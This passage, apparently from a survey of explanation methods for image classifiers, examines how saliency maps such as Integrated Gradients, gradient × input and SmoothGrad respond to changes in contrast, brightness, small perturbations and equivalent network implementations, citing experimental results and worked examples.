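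The gradients were also much larger at low $\alpha$ than at full brightness, where they were nearly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that strong, distinctive patterns produce the initial prediction and that weaker ones then adjust it slightly. However, they took gradients of the softmax score, which exaggerates how much the gradient shrinks. In the formula for $\nabla P_c$ given earlier, the weights on the differences between logit gradients add up to $P_c(1 - P_c)$. This is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.006 at a score of 0.994, so softmax alone can shrink the gradient by a factor of about 40. Softmax can also change the pattern by shifting weight from one rival class to another. The camera maps don't separate these effects from changes in the logit gradient.

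A saturated score can stay high after many deletions, so one edited photograph is weak evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ranked the pixels of 150 images by their gradients and again by their IG scores with a black baseline. For each ranking, they blacked out the top 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the image, in 50 steps of 100 and averaged the drop in the score. Deleting the pixels that IG ranked highest lowered the score more. They also compared the two methods on 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They had picked images whose score fell sharply when they deleted the contents of the box, so it is reasonable to expect a good map to highlight that area. IG put a larger share of its attribution inside the boxes than the gradient did on 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

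So IG was better than the gradient at finding pixels whose removal lowers the score. The gradient instead shows which pixels would slightly change a nearly flat score, and those may well be in the background.

### Scaling towards black or towards grey

Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the raw pixels, so their images faded to black. Normalised images fade to the average colour instead, which is close to grey. If $p$ is a raw pixel, $m$ the average colour and $z = p - m$ the number the network receives, then dimming the photograph gives

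$$\alpha p - m = \alpha z - (1 - \alpha)\,m.$$

The last term acts like an extra bias in the first layer, and it grows as the picture gets darker. The maps of a network without biases can therefore still change when a photograph fades to black. The shift is also a complication in itself. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that adding a constant to the input can alter the maps many methods produce, even when it has no effect on the model.

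Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of ImageNet validation images by scaling them after normalisation, which is the case the theory covers. AlexNet's classification accuracy dropped strongly as the contrast fell, while the accuracy of an AlexNet trained without biases stayed the same. Neither network was specially trained for contrast changes.

Hesse and colleagues then compared maps of a few images at full contrast and at 0.3 contrast. For the network without biases, gradient × input and IG gave maps that agreed with each other and looked the same at both contrasts. For the regular AlexNet, the two methods gave visibly different maps, and each method's map changed with the contrast. Hesse and colleagues show these changes only by example and don't measure their size.

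They measured the gap between gradient × input and IG at full contrast over the whole validation set. For each pixel, they divided the absolute difference between the two scores by the absolute IG score, and averaged the results. They also recorded top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest scores.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap with biases | Gap without biases |
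|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small gaps that remain without biases come from approximating the IG integral with a finite number of steps. The large gaps, of 79 to 98%, are indirect evidence that the gradient changes as contrast rises, because the two maps would be identical if it stayed the same. This evidence covers far more images than the example maps do.

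It's harder to say how different the maps look. A blank map and a map with every IG score doubled would both have a gap of 100% from IG, but the doubled map would look the same as IG after rescaling for display. The measure also gives a lot of weight to pixels with IG scores near zero.

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points, which is encouraging for anyone who wants maps that don't depend on contrast. The maps didn't seem to get worse either. Hesse and colleagues blurred pixels in order from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring and measured how well the class's logit was preserved. IG scored 7.57 on the regular AlexNet, and gradient × input scored 7.38 on the one without biases, compared with 3.7 to 3.8 for random maps. But the bias-free networks were newly trained, so their maps can't explain the decisions of a regular AlexNet that is already in use.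 The ResNet-50 was also a variant built to train without batch normalisation, and Hesse and colleagues advise users to check first whether their own model can do without biases.

### A flat output with steep gradients

IG is supposed to deal with saturation by collecting gradients from the part of the path where the output is still changing. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) checked where its scores come from. They applied IG to logits with a zero baseline, which makes images fade to grey as they are scaled down. For each of 2,500 ImageNet images, they split the integral at the point on the path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. This gives an early map and a late map that add up to the ordinary IG map.

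| Network | Contrast at the cut (average) | Size of late map relative to early map | Cosine similarity of early and late maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.47 |

The late map accounts for only a tenth of the rise in the logit, but it was larger than the early map in all three networks, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. The full IG map also resembled the late map more. For Inception-v3, its cosine similarity was 0.88 with the late map and 0.63 with the early one. When Miglani and colleagues moved the cut to 99% of the rise, the late map was still larger for Inception-v3 (1.6 times the size of the early one), about the same size for ResNet-50, and smaller only for VGG-19.

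This is possible because the gradient can be large even where the output is flat. Along the path from zero, the output changes at the rate $w \cdot x$, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose the image is (1, 1) and the gradient over the second half of the path is (5, −5). The output doesn't change in that half, but IG adds 2.5 to the first pixel's score and subtracts 2.5 from the second's. Completeness still holds because these changes sum to zero. The late part of the path is also longer, so more of these scores can accumulate there.

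In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues plotted a network's output and gradient as one photograph brightened from black. Between $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1, the output hardly changed, but the gradient stayed large, at about ten times the output's rate of change along the path. They found that gradients at different contrasts tend to be correlated, so instead of cancelling out over the whole path, they accumulate on pixels that have little to do with the class. Their method replaces the straight path with one that, at each step, moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest derivatives closer to their final values. The pixel scores still sum to the total change in output, and the maps are less noisy.

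Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the early map. In a deletion test on Inception-v3, they compared removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. The difference in effect was 0.28 for the early map, 0.25 for full IG and 0.16 for the late map, and the order was the same for the other two networks. The test may favour the early map somewhat, because it replaces pixels with the same grey that the path starts from.

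The cosine similarities in the table are also the best available measure of how contrast changes a map. The early and late maps come from the same image and network, and differ only in the range of contrasts over which they sum gradient × input. In a bias-free network their similarity would be exactly 1. Values of 0.26 to 0.47 mean that the maps are partly similar, but much of the low-contrast pattern is gone at high contrast. Softmax can't explain this change, because these are logit maps.

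### Are faded images a fair test?

A photograph dimmed to 5% of its brightness is unlike most of a classifier's training images. The gradients computed on it might therefore reflect how the classifier handles unusual inputs, and be of little use for understanding the original picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that the training photographs presumably included some dark ones, so GoogLeNet should cope with changes in intensity. They also speculate that raising the intensity from a suitable baseline activates in turn the neurons that contribute to the prediction, which would make the path informative even when its images are unrealistic. They do not test this second idea.

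The saturation curves support the first part above about $\alpha = 0.2$, where GoogLeNet already gave most images nearly their final score. They don't support it below that, where most of the rise happens. AlexNet's loss of accuracy at low contrast also suggests that faded images are unusual inputs for some networks, although those images were faded to grey and came from a different experiment.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) argue in *COSE* that we can't justify any expectation about how a map should respond to images outside the training distribution. They therefore test only with image changes that they also applied during training, including changes in brightness and contrast. They expect the map to change if the predicted class changes, and otherwise to stay the same. Grad-CAM did best overall by this standard. The scores combine brightness and contrast with blurring, rotation and other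 changes, so they don't show the effect of contrast alone.

The objection is a real problem for using IG to explain a prediction, because most of the completeness total may come from images that the network handles badly. But the finding that maps change with contrast doesn't depend on whether faded images are common, because the gradient at a faded image is still the correct derivative of the network there.

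### When brightness decides the class

A change in the map seems like a nuisance when dimming the image leaves its class the same, as with a picture of a camera. In other tasks, such as reading medical scans, the class can depend on brightness. *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy, 2023) uses an extreme case, with synthetic images that each contain a grey circle among 50 to 70 small squares of random brightness. The class depends only on the circle's brightness. Circles with values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240 all belong to the first class, and other bands belong to two other classes.

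A CNN with enough channels classified 98.2% of new images correctly, and a much smaller one 91.7%, against a base rate of 35.3%. In a middle layer of the small network, each channel responded to a particular range of brightness. Biases make these ranges possible, because a ReLU needs one to switch on at a brightness other than zero. Dimming an image so that a circle's brightness falls from 140 to 42 changes the correct class from the first to the second. A bias-free network that received these raw values would have to give both images the same class, so it would misclassify at least one of them, even though its saliency maps would not change with contrast.

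Ordinary maps were also poorly suited to this task because Guided Backpropagation tends to emphasise edges, while the circle's brightness is visible throughout its interior. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy had to modify the method, replacing the derivative for single pixels with one for typical patterns in small patches. On many test images, the new maps highlighted the inside of the circle.

### Later measurements of brightness and contrast

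No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied contrast over a range and reported how much the maps change at each step. The closest ones mix contrast with other image changes. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (October 2026) raised the brightness and contrast of skin lesion photographs by 15% and compared the maps before and after. But they tried only this one strength, and their stability score averages the result with those for four other changes, such as blurring and JPEG compression. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, compares maps of clean and corrupted blood images using two kinds of noise and blur.

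The most systematic data on brightness come from *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen, 2023). They added a constant between −95 and 95 to the brightness of 391 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They tracked the new map's correlation with the original map and the probability of the correct class, then divided the stability of the correlation by the stability of the probability. A score below 1 means the map is less stable than the prediction. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) reports similar scores for biological images.

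| Method | ImageNet, brightness ±95 | Biological images, brightness ±20 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 0.90 |

On ImageNet, the three methods based on the true gradient were much less stable than the prediction. Training the network on images with altered colours and brightness made almost no difference. The scores on the biological data look much better, but the changes tested there were less than a quarter as large. Both studies chose the range of changes so that the probability of the right class fell by at least 10% at one end, so the maps of a more fragile classifier get an easier test.

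Guided Backpropagation's high score is not a reason to prefer it. Tětková and Hansen found that it did poorly when they blacked out the pixels it ranked highest, and they cite earlier work in which it partly reconstructed the image, largely independently of the network. Adding brightness doesn't move edges, so a map that mostly traces edges will hardly change.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied the opposite tendency, where a map follows the image's brightness too closely. They trained CNNs to tell animals from vehicles in images stored as hue, lightness and saturation, then darkened or brightened the test images. For IG and three of the four other methods, the lightness channel's share of the attribution rose in bright images and fell in dark ones, whether or not lightness had helped to predict the class in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that the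 maps mainly reflect the test image rather than what the model learned. But for methods that multiply by the input, some of this effect comes from the multiplication itself. With gradient × input on a linear model, for example, doubling one channel doubles that channel's scores without changing the others.

A companion experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of how brightness is encoded. They laid a translucent, brightening watermark over pictures of cats and dogs, and trained one set of networks with the usual encoding, where 1 is the brightest value, and another with an inverted encoding, where 0 is the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about equally accurate. With the usual encoding, the watermark raised the attribution of the area it covered for every method. With the inverted encoding, the watermark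 lowered that attribution for two methods in all three training conditions, and for IG in two of the three. Inverting the encoding changes zero, the usual baseline, from black to white, so the bright watermark is close to the baseline instead of far from it.

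## How much can a saliency map change when the image barely changes?

Two photographs that look identical, and that a network classifies identically, can have saliency maps with little in common. Two pixels are enough to show why. The function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

is a small ReLU network without biases. Its output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first image and (0, 1) at the second. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline also move all the credit from one pixel to the other. None of these gradients is wrong. At the first image, only the first pixel affects the output if we change it very slightly.

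### Curvature and region borders

The second derivatives of the score $S$ give the rate at which the gradient changes. If the matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds these derivatives, then for a small change $\delta$ to the image

$$w(x + \delta) - w(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A gradient saliency map $w(x)$ can change a lot when the image changes by a small $\delta$, even if the score hardly moves, changing by only about $w(x) \cdot \delta$. For example, $x + 0.01 \sin(200x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative varies between −1 and 3.

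The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the borders between regions, so $H$ is zero everywhere else. The gradient's change over a short distance therefore depends on how many borders are crossed and how large the jump is at each. Sarpong and Commey write that a small perturbation can make this change arbitrarily large. That can't be literally true for the gradient of a fixed ReLU network, because the network has finitely many regions and therefore finitely many gradients.

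Smilkov and colleagues examined these jumps by plotting the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that looked the same. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

### Photographs that look the same

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that measures each neuron's activity against a reference image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, had classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

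The maps look less changed than their overlap suggests. In an image of about 50,000 pixels, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so the noisy maps were still related to the originals. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise changed local patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape.

Changes designed to alter the map affected it much more. Their effect was significant even when no pixel value changed by more than 2, and they could shift the whole map to another part of the picture. In one case, SqueezeNet still correctly recognised a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above it. IG was the most stable of the three methods, and maps were more stable for CIFAR-10's small images than for ImageNet photographs.

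Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, required the network's entire output to stay nearly constant, not just the predicted class. For each of six methods, including Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, they made barely visible changes to 100 ImageNet photographs so that each one's map closely resembled that of an unrelated picture. For example, the map for a photograph of a dog came to resemble the map for a cat. The median change in the output was around 0.001. The main experiment used VGG-16, and they obtained similar results on three other architectures.

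These are worst cases found by deliberate search. They show that a stable output doesn't guarantee a stable map, but not how often maps change this much by accident.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the number of pixels. Their simplest model is a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, for which a change $\delta$ alters each pixel's score by the relative amount

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

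Many tiny changes can add up in $w \cdot \delta$, so in the worst case the effect grows with the size of the image. But this amount is the same for every pixel, so it makes the map stronger or weaker without changing its pattern. The scaling that Ghorbani and colleagues apply to each map would remove it. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two parts with different weights, as in $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

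### The geometric account

Dombrowski and colleagues consider the surface formed by all images that give the same output as the original. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the images with output 1.01 form a corner at (1.01, 1.01), with one arm running down and the other to the left. Our two images lie on different arms, so their gradients are at right angles.

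To obtain a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta t}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $q$ with the same output, and as long as the gradient stays away from zero,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, q).$$

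Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. On a strongly folded surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the images, which is a second reason similar images can have different maps. The bound goes to infinity as $\beta$ does, so it sets no limit for a ReLU network.

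A small $\beta$ rounds off the corners. In our example with $\beta = 1$, the gradients at the two images become about (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503). Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the original network for predictions and using the softplus version only to compute the map. With a $\beta$ of around 1, this largely recovered the original maps from the manipulated photographs. However, the map now describes a different function from the one making the predictions. In our example, the softplus version outputs 1.70 at (1.01, 1) instead of 1.01.

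### What SmoothGrad's averaging does

SmoothGrad has a similar effect. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it gives about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53) for our two images. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU and noise with a nearly normal distribution, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is the same as switching to softplus. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, the average is $w$ times the share of noisy copies that leave the ReLU on, which changes smoothly with $x$. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, but the two methods produced similar-looking maps there and resisted manipulation about equally well. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

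For a network of any depth, the average gradient over all possible noise equals the gradient of the average score. SmoothGrad therefore approximates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies of the image have pixel values outside the valid range, and estimates that this adds further noise, in a proportion as high as 12.6%.

Stability is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that a map which never changes is perfectly stable and useless. They therefore also measure how well a map $\Phi$ predicts the effect of subtracting a random change $I$ from the image:

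$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved both stability and infidelity, for which lower values are better. By contrast, the analysis in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) finds a trade-off between stability and accuracy. The experiments by Kiourti, Singh and colleagues in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) seem to support this trade-off, since SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity.

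The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity with much the same deletion test as Ancona and colleagues. That test suits IG and gradient × input better than maps of local sensitivity, such as SmoothGrad's. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing these two kinds of map separately.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) provides a guarantee for a particular image, which these averages do not. It produces a certified map that stays the same under every change to the image below a certain total size.

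### Training networks with steadier gradients

Training the network to have less curvature is an alternative to smoothing the map. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined weight decay, which keeps the weights small, with a penalty on the Hessian and the use of softplus in place of ReLU. They added random noise of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the correlation between the maps before and after.

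| Method | Ordinary network | Low-curvature network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The noise test is better evidence about everyday instability than the manipulated photographs, because nobody designed the noise to be disruptive. A correlation of 0.32 means an ordinary network's gradient map changes a lot under noise that affects accuracy comparatively little. Moderate weight decay raised accuracy, but strong settings of any of the three techniques lowered it.

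A Hessian can also be small just because the gradient is small. Multiplying a function by 0.01 shrinks both but leaves the pattern of the map just as unstable. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the size of the Hessian by that of the gradient, and prove that this ratio limits the relative change in the gradient. They also subtract $\log 2 / \beta$ from softplus so that it outputs zero at zero, which would bring the output in our example back from 1.70 to about 1.005. They report more stable gradients with no loss of accuracy.

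Recent results for adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly altered images chosen to cause errors, are less encouraging. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it made maps steadier under random noise but worsened their relative output stability. This measure, one of several ratios described in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the feature maps inside the network. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the stability ratio for gradient maps (lower is better).

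| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9%, 11.03 | 79.9%, 13.12 | 80.3%, 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 2.33 | 80.5%, 2.55 | 80.8%, 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3%, 2.74 | 70.8%, 2.88 | 66.6%, 2.77 |

Blurring improved the ratio, but it stayed worse than with ordinary training on all three datasets. The ratio is hard to interpret because adversarial training is meant to make the output change less. This shrinks the denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the maps change no more than before.

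Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and asked how much they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the map made them trust the classification. Agreement was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and blurring, although the latter were about ten percentage points less accurate.

### Following the network step by step

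Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, object to relying on a single gradient because it is only a tangent to a curved function. Their method blurs the pixels with small gradients, shifts the others to favour the chosen class, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The pixels that remain unblurred form the map. Without the recomputation, the method would produce an ordinary linear map, so the difference between the two maps reflects how non-linear the network is as the image changes.

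The best example is a photograph of two dogs, which the Xception network labelled "English springer" with a probability of 99.98% and "Border collie" with 0.01%. The linear maps for both classes highlighted both dogs about equally. The non-linear map for the springer highlighted the dog in front, and the one for the collie highlighted the dog behind. In a picture of a hummingbird on a feeder, the non-linear map for "whistle" highlighted only the feeder, while the linear map also highlighted the bird.

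Rosenzweig and colleagues provided very little evidence. They showed eight images and compared the maps closely for only two, which they picked because the network seemed especially non-linear there. Grad-CAM did about as well as their method on the hummingbird. When they blurred the pixels that their maps selected, the class probability fell in most cases but rose for "swimming trunks" and "goldfish". Their procedure also isn't guaranteed to converge, because it can't restore a pixel it has blurred, so they searched its path for the point where the class probability was highest.

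They also did not test whether slightly different photographs lead to similar maps. Recomputing the gradient does not make it stable, and an early jump could change the edits that follow. The maps are also hard to interpret, because the method edits the image until the class probability is high, above 95% in some cases. The collie map shows which parts of the photograph can be turned into strong evidence for a collie, but those may not be the parts that produced the original probability of 0.01%.

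### A faulty explanation or an unstable function?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the gradient correctly describes how sensitive the network is at each of the two images, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that much of the fluctuation is "essentially meaningless local variations", though they allow that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

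Both can be right, because they concern changes of different sizes. At (1.01, 1), raising the second pixel of our example by 0.001 does nothing, as the gradient of (1, 0) predicts. Raising it by 0.1 lifts the output by 0.09, though the gradient still predicts no change. Under Yeh and colleagues' measure, the map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient if $I$ changes one pixel at a time by a vanishing amount. For larger random changes, it is a smoothed form of IG. So an unstable gradient map can correctly describe the effect of minute changes even if it is a poor guide to any change big enough to see.

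Kiourti and colleagues want to separate the attribution method's faults from the network's. They point out that common stability tests use noise that often changes the prediction. In their example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy images when the uniform noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. They therefore count two images as similar only if their logits for the predicted class are also similar. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, while the order under older measures changed.

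But the logits of the generated images they show can differ by as much as 5, enough to change the odds against a rival class with a fixed logit by a factor of about 150. Even if the logits matched exactly, a difference between the maps would not have to be the method's fault. The two images in our example have the same output but different gradients, and both gradients are correct. The manipulated photographs of 2019 show that trained networks behave the same way.

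Ghorbani and colleagues' defence also depends on the map being a true derivative. It works for the input gradient and, in a weaker sense, for IG, whose scores are exact sums of derivatives along a path, but not for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation maps changed much less than the gradient under random noise, but they don't describe the network's sensitivity at either image.

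## Can the map change while every prediction stays the same?

For most attribution methods, the map can change while every prediction stays the same. Rearranging a network's layers, re-encoding its pixels or adding the same amount to all its logits leaves the predictions unchanged, but each alters some saliency maps. The input gradient does not change when the layers are rearranged or the pixels re-encoded, but adding to the logits can change it if the map explains a logit. IG also stays the same when the layers are rearranged, but it stays the same under re-encoding only with a suitable baseline.

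### Two networks that compute one function

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical maps. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that a network with more weights than it needs can compute the same function in several ways, and that which one training produces may depend on the random initialization.

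Their 2017 paper contains a pair of small networks that shows which methods fail:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the sums inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, neither sum is positive, so both networks output 0. The two networks therefore have the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1.

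IG with a baseline of (0, 0) averages the gradient along the path $(3t, t)$. The output stays at zero until $t = ½$, and after that the gradient is (1, −1), so the average is (½, −½). Multiplying this by the input gives (1.5, −0.5). The calculation uses only the function, so it gives the same result for $f$ and $g$.

DeepLIFT is also applied here with (0, 0) as the reference image. Between the reference and the input, the sum inside the outer ReLU of $f$ rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives this ReLU an average slope of ½. The two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the sum, and multiplying by the slope gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the constant is inside the first ReLU, so the outer sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

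| Method | Map for $f$ at (3, 1) | Map for $g$ at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Guided Backpropagation happens to give both networks the same map here, but that map assigns zero to the second input, although raising that input lowers the output. Replacing $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with the equivalent $-x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ changes the map to (1, −1), because the signal of −1 now reaches $x_2$ without passing through an active ReLU. In an earlier example from 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues compared five methods on another pair of equivalent networks at the input (1, 1), and only IG gave both networks the same map.

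Derivatives obey the chain rule, so backpropagation gives the same gradient however we divide the function into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues say DeepLIFT fails because ratios of finite differences don't obey this rule. But the two sides of the formula they give to show this are equal when each layer is a single number, because the intermediate differences cancel. The ratios break the rule only when a neuron combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

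DeepLIFT's second answer has some justification. If we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 3 first, the output rises by 2, and raising $x_2$ to 1 then lowers it by 1, which gives (2, −1). In the opposite order, $x_2$ has no effect and $x_1$ adds 1, which gives (1, 0). IG's scores are the average of the two in this example. Integrating the gradient along any fixed path satisfies implementation invariance, so the requirement doesn't single out one correct map. However, DeepLIFT's answer depends on the position of a constant. That is a defect if the map is meant to show which inputs produced the output, though someone who wants to know how the layers compute the output might well want the two maps to differ.

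### A shift that the biases cancel

Implementation invariance applies to networks that receive the same numbers. Kindermans and colleagues considered what happens if the numbers change and the network changes with them. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$. Add a fixed image $m$ to every input and replace the bias with $b - w \cdot m$. The neuron then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b = z.$$

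All later layers receive the same values as before, so every output stays the same. The gradient also stays the same, because adding a constant does not affect a derivative. Input invariance is the requirement that the map not change when the model fully compensates for a transformation, as it does here.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, small images of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted its biases to make a second network for values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They write that they used a CNN, but they describe a three-layer perceptron with 1,024 ReLUs per layer, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The same algebra nearly works for CNNs, but many convolutional layers surround the image with a border of zeros, which must shift too for the cancellation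 to be exact at the edges.

The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet (a method for finding the input patterns that excite a network's neurons) gave the same heatmaps for both networks. Results were mixed for methods that divide up the output. One of them, Deep Taylor Decomposition, splits each neuron's output among its inputs relative to a reference point. With zero as the reference point, it is equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation. PatternAttribution instead derives the reference point from how the data vary. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a second shift, in which $m$ was a checkerboard.

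| Method | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed |
| IG, black baseline | same | changed |
| Deep Taylor, zero reference | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution | same | same |

SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

A linear model with two pixels shows how the map can change. Let $w = (2, 1)$ and let the image be (1, 0), a white stroke next to black background. Gradient × input is (2, 0). The shift subtracts 1 from each pixel, so the image becomes (0, −1) and gradient × input becomes (0, −1). All the credit has moved from the stroke to the background. IG with a zero baseline gives the same two maps, and both are correct for their baselines. Zero means white after the shift, so the second map compares the image with a blank white one, and the two differ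 only in the background.

### Should the baseline move with the data?

One reply is that a baseline represents a particular image, so it should change with the encoding. Black, for example, is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. If we move the baseline from $x'$ to $x' + m$, every point on IG's path also moves by $m$. The second network's gradient at each shifted point equals the first network's gradient at the original point, and the difference between image and baseline is unchanged, so the two maps are identical.

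Kindermans and colleagues use a checkerboard shift as a counterexample to the black baseline. Their baseline is a uniform image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, recomputed after each shift. If the shift is uniform, the map stays the same. The checkerboard shift turns a black image into a checkerboard, but the recomputed baseline is still uniform, so the checkerboard appears in the map.

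They also designed a shift to produce a particular map. Gradient × input at the shifted image is $w(x) \odot (x + m)$, so to obtain a map $\hat{s}$ for one chosen digit they solved for

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{w(x)} - x,$$

dividing pixel by pixel. For $\hat{s}$ they used a hand-drawn cat, and they limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then showed up in gradient × input, in IG with either baseline and in Deep Taylor with a zero reference, as an explanation of how the network had recognised a digit.

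The reply still holds for both examples, because the argument for moving the baseline by $m$ applies to any $m$, including an image of a cat. The checkerboard makes one rule for finding black fail, but taking the smallest value of each pixel separately, over the whole dataset, would give a baseline that moves correctly with every constant shift. Kindermans and colleagues grant that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but they object that such fixes work case by case and that other transformations need other fixes. They also note that anyone would spot a cat in a map of a digit, but a similar distortion in a model of speech or text could go unnoticed.

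### Several baselines can qualify

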